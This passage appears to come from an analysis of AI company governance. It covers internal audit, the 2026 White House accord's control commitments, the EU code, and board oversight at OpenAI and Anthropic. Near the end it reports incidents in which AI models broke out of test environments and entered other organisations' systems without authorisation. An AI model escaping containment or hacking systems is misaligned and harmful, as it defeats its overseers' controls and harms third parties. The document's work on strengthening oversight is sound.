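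Schuett's suggestion that whistleblowers could go to internal audit looks stronger after the OpenAI dismissals, since the information would stay inside the company. The auditor can also turn a tip into evidence without exposing its source. If someone tells her that a business partner has unlogged access to an unreleased model, she can review all partners' access, as she might have done anyway, and report what she finds.

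SB 53 would protect a whistleblower from retaliation for taking a concern to an internal auditor only if the act covers reports made to her. An auditor normally has no authority over the people she audits, so she would have to be a covered employee with authority to investigate. A company that wants staff to bring concerns to her should therefore make assessing the risk of critical safety incidents an explicit part of her job. If she also runs the reporting channel, somebody from outside should check that she passes everything on.

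Staff will report concerns to the internal auditor only if they trust her, and they may not, because executives sometimes order auditors to drop findings. A company should therefore let whistleblowers choose between the auditor and a non-executive director, so that neither can block a report alone. If the accusation is against the chief executive, the auditor should take it directly to the non-executive directors and preserve the relevant records. The directors should then hire outside lawyers to investigate.

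## Who checks what AI company boards are told today?

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how companies should control their most capable AI models. Infosecurity Magazine lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised, among other things, to have an internal team check whether their safety controls work. If that team is an internal audit function, the companies have agreed to set up something Schuett could not find at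 any frontier developer in 2024.

### Is the accord's internal team internal audit?

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will run controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems. It will "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work as intended and that "any issues are remediated". It will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls. "An independent committee of the board of directors" will receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, and will ensure that the company fixes any problems.

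The word "independent" describes the outside auditor and the board committee but not the internal team. A company could therefore keep its promise with a team that works for the executive in charge of the controls. In the three lines model, that team would be in the second line, even if it did good work.

But the passage on the board committee refers to "internal and external auditors", and the internal team is the only group in the accord that could be the internal auditors. So the drafters probably had something like internal audit in mind. The table compares the usual features of internal audit with what the companies agreed to.

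| Usual feature of internal audit | The accord's wording on the internal team |
|---|---|
| The board appoints and dismisses its head | Leaves open who chooses the team |
| It reports to directors | A board committee is to receive internal auditors' reports |
| It has free access to records and people | The company will "empower" the team, without further detail |
| It does not run or repair what it examines | The team is to "ensure" that issues are remediated |
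| It can test what management tells the board | Covers controls, monitoring and detection |

Lawyers disagree about what the team must do when it finds a problem. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a team that fixes any issues itself. In The National Law Review's analysis, the team only determines whether the company is fixing them. The second reading fits internal audit much better, because auditors do not give assurance on their own recent work.

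The phrase "operating as intended" could also narrow the team's work too much. Wells Fargo's internal auditors confirmed that a control was catching cheats, as intended, but did not ask why there were so many.

The accord is mainly about controls, and checking controls is different from checking board papers. The invented developer released 14 models in a quarter and told its board about 12. An internal team should discover the control failure that let two releases skip the safety review, but its task doesn't require it to read the paper that went to the directors. However, the committee would receive both the team's report and management's, and a careful director might notice that one mentions 14 releases and the other 12.

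This comparison works only if the reports reach the committee separately. Suppose that management, the internal team and the outside auditor each have a 30% chance of leaving a given problem out of their reports. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all three leave it out is

0.3³ ≈ 3%.

Now suppose that one executive edits all three reports before the committee sees them, and that he removes the problem 20% of the time. The chance that the committee hears nothing rises to

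0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³ ≈ 22%.

These numbers are invented, but three sources lose most of their benefit if one person controls them all. The accord gives the committee the right reports but doesn't settle who may change them before they reach it.

### What the signatures do not settle

The internal team would be checking the work of the executives who signed the accord. Those executives can hire the team themselves, but only the board can create a board committee or protect the team's head from dismissal by the chief executive. A director who wants to know whether her company has kept its promise could start by asking for the board resolution that set up the committee and the document that states who can dismiss the team's head.

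The accord covers the outside auditor in slightly more detail, but the National Law Review points out that it contains no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish the results. A company can choose and pay its own evaluator. The accord also doesn't specify how the board committee should operate or what it must do if an auditor reports a serious problem. The committee might hear that a control has failed, ask management to look into it, and leave the model in service.

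No federal agency supervises compliance with the accord, and it contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break public commitments. To do that, the commission would need a commitment specific enough for it to prove a breach. Cato asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and proving that a company had failed to "empower" a team would be at least as hard.

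Cato also asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action by the government. Such protection would encourage companies to get audited, but it would also make a bad finding much more damaging to management. Executives sometimes order internal auditors to drop findings even when much less is at stake.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. Either process could settle most of these questions with little effort. One sentence giving the board committee the power to appoint and dismiss the head of the internal team would do more to make that team an internal audit function than several pages on testing methods.

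### Assurance to the board under the EU's code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific about who should give directors assurance. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 covers responsibility for "systemic" risks, roughly the risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

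Signatories to the code agree to assign responsibility for overseeing how the company handles these risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance about it to the board or a similar independent body. These roles closely follow the division between a board and the three lines. The code gives a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent, as an example of who could be responsible for the assurance.

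A signatory still has considerable freedom. Its arrangements have to suit its own structure and risks, and an "equivalent" of internal audit could be much weaker than internal audit itself. The assurance is about whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. An auditor could examine those processes thoroughly without ever comparing a board paper with the records behind it, although a good auditor would probably treat reporting to directors as part of the process.

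Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8, and Meta refused to sign. Microsoft and Amazon had therefore accepted a fairly specific commitment on assurance in Europe a year before the White House meeting.

### Stock exchange rules

A company that lists its shares on a stock exchange also has to follow the exchange's rules. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal audit. They can hire an outside firm to do the work, as long as it is not the firm that audits their accounts, and newly listed companies have a year to comply. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in early 2013 but withdrew it a few months later, after companies objected to the cost.

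The difference between the exchanges may matter less for safety than it seems. The New York rule is meant to give management and the audit committee regular assessments of risk management and internal controls, but a company could satisfy it with a team that spends nearly all its time on financial controls. Many Nasdaq companies have internal audit anyway, partly because federal law requires them to assess their financial controls every year and they need staff to do the testing. At an AI developer on either exchange, the directors would still have to tell the auditors to examine safety reports.

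### OpenAI

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation oversees safety at OpenAI. Under an agreement OpenAI reached with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025, the committee has the unusual power to require extra safeguards and to halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the for-profit company, whose meetings he can attend as an observer. This keeps him at some distance from the business while letting him hear what the company's directors hear. But management briefs those directors too, so attending their meetings doesn't give him a different source of information.

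In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The people who want to release a model therefore supply much of the information the committee needs to decide whether to stop them. Kolter's expertise, like Christiano's, is of little help with results he isn't shown.

The committee's chair has testified that it has delayed releases, so it does not simply approve whatever management puts in front of it. Some unwelcome information must have reached the committee, or its members must have asked for more. This is encouraging, but only about cases in which the committee knew enough to worry. If a briefing left out a serious problem and the release went ahead, the committee's record would look the same as if there had been no problem.

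The committee's power to halt releases also comes too late to prevent some dangers. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments during testing, when there was no release to halt. To prevent another such incident, the committee would have to hear about weak test environments, or earlier and smaller escapes, while the model was still in development.

The internal team that Brockman promised in the accord is the closest OpenAI has publicly come to assigning someone inside the company to check on management for the directors. The accord leaves the company to make the choices that will determine whether the team is independent of management. The assessors OpenAI named in November are outsiders, but they are examining models, training and alignment tests, which don't include comparing the committee's briefings with the company's records. The committee's powers alone therefore don't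 establish whether anyone independent of management checks what it is told.

### Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary document which the company could still change, states that Anthropic had applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. The New York Stock Exchange's requirement to have internal audit would therefore not apply to it.

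Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board, so one of the executives the directors supervise also leads their meetings.

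Anthropic's directors have appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as lead independent director and set up a safety and risk committee. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report on the filing carried in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee looks much like the independent one the accord calls for.

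Anthropic says the Trust appointed Narasimhan to the board, and credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. This experience is relevant because a drug company's chief executive knows what it is like to have outsiders check his company's test results before it can sell a product. But he runs one of the world's largest drug makers, so he can give Anthropic only a small part of his time. With two members, the committee will depend heavily on whoever selects and summarises its evidence.

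Because the Trust has so much power over the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some of the usual requirements. It is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. A member of management will therefore have some influence over who joins the board that supervises management, although the Trust still elects the majority. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, whose members must all be independent within a year of the listing.

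The Trust is a further check on management, but like the board, it may not learn of problems. Trustees can remove directors who oversee safety badly, but only if they know the oversight is bad. If they learn this mainly from the directors, and the directors learn about safety mainly from executives, information about a problem has to survive two sets of summaries before the trustees can act. An internal auditor who could also report to the trustees would give them more direct information. She would find it awkward to report on the directors who decide whether she keeps her job, so the Trust would have to protect her from them.

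Under Anthropic's safety policy, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report that relies on marginal risk. Marginal risk is especially hard for part-time directors to check because it depends on how dangerous other companies' models are as well as Anthropic's own. They would need to know which rival models the staff chose for the comparison, and whether a different choice would have changed the conclusion.

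The filing also shows that telling directors a model is not ready could be expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay one supplier about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available. The company could use the computers for research during a pause, but it would owe the money even without a new model to sell.

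Anthropic has disclosed which directors oversee safety and how most of the board is chosen. METR is the clearest example of an independent organization with a public role in examining the company's risks. However, its role is to assess those risks, and a board paper could omit some of its findings. As a signatory of the accord, Anthropic has also promised an internal team that checks its controls. The membership of the safety and risk committee does not show whether that team, or anyone else outside management's control, compares the committee's papers with the evidence.

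### When did the boards learn of the 2026 incidents?

The accord's wording about models that hack other systems followed several disclosures by AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has acknowledged four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

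Once an incident is publicly disclosed, directors can read about it in the news if they didn't already know, as OpenAI's board did with ChatGPT. The disclosure doesn't establish whether management had told them earlier, or how much.

Anthropic's share sale provides slightly better evidence. Hindustan Times reports that the prospectus cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. Federal law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a filing, so most of Anthropic's directors should have known about the incidents by 26 October at the latest, well after the incidents became public.

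The prospectus also gives directors a reason to check what management tells them. If it contains a serious misstatement, investors can sue the directors who signed it. To defend themselves, they generally have to show that they made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe the document was true. This test is stricter than Delaware's rule on reliance. A director who wanted to be safe could have asked someone who hadn't written the prospectus to compare its account of the incidents with the company's records. But this duty covers a document for investors, and the next quarterly safety paper will not carry the same liability.

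Outsiders can't judge whether management kept a board properly informed unless they know when staff noticed an incident and when the directors heard of it. Suppose a model enters another company's system on 3 February, staff discover this on 10 May, and the company announces it on 1 June. The announcement would look the same whether the directors heard on 12 May or 31 May. If they heard on 12 May, management told them promptly and the failure was in the monitoring. If they heard on 31 May, management kept them uninformed for three weeks, perhaps while it decided what to say in public.

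A company could publish when staff discovered an incident and when the directors heard of it without giving away anything about its models.
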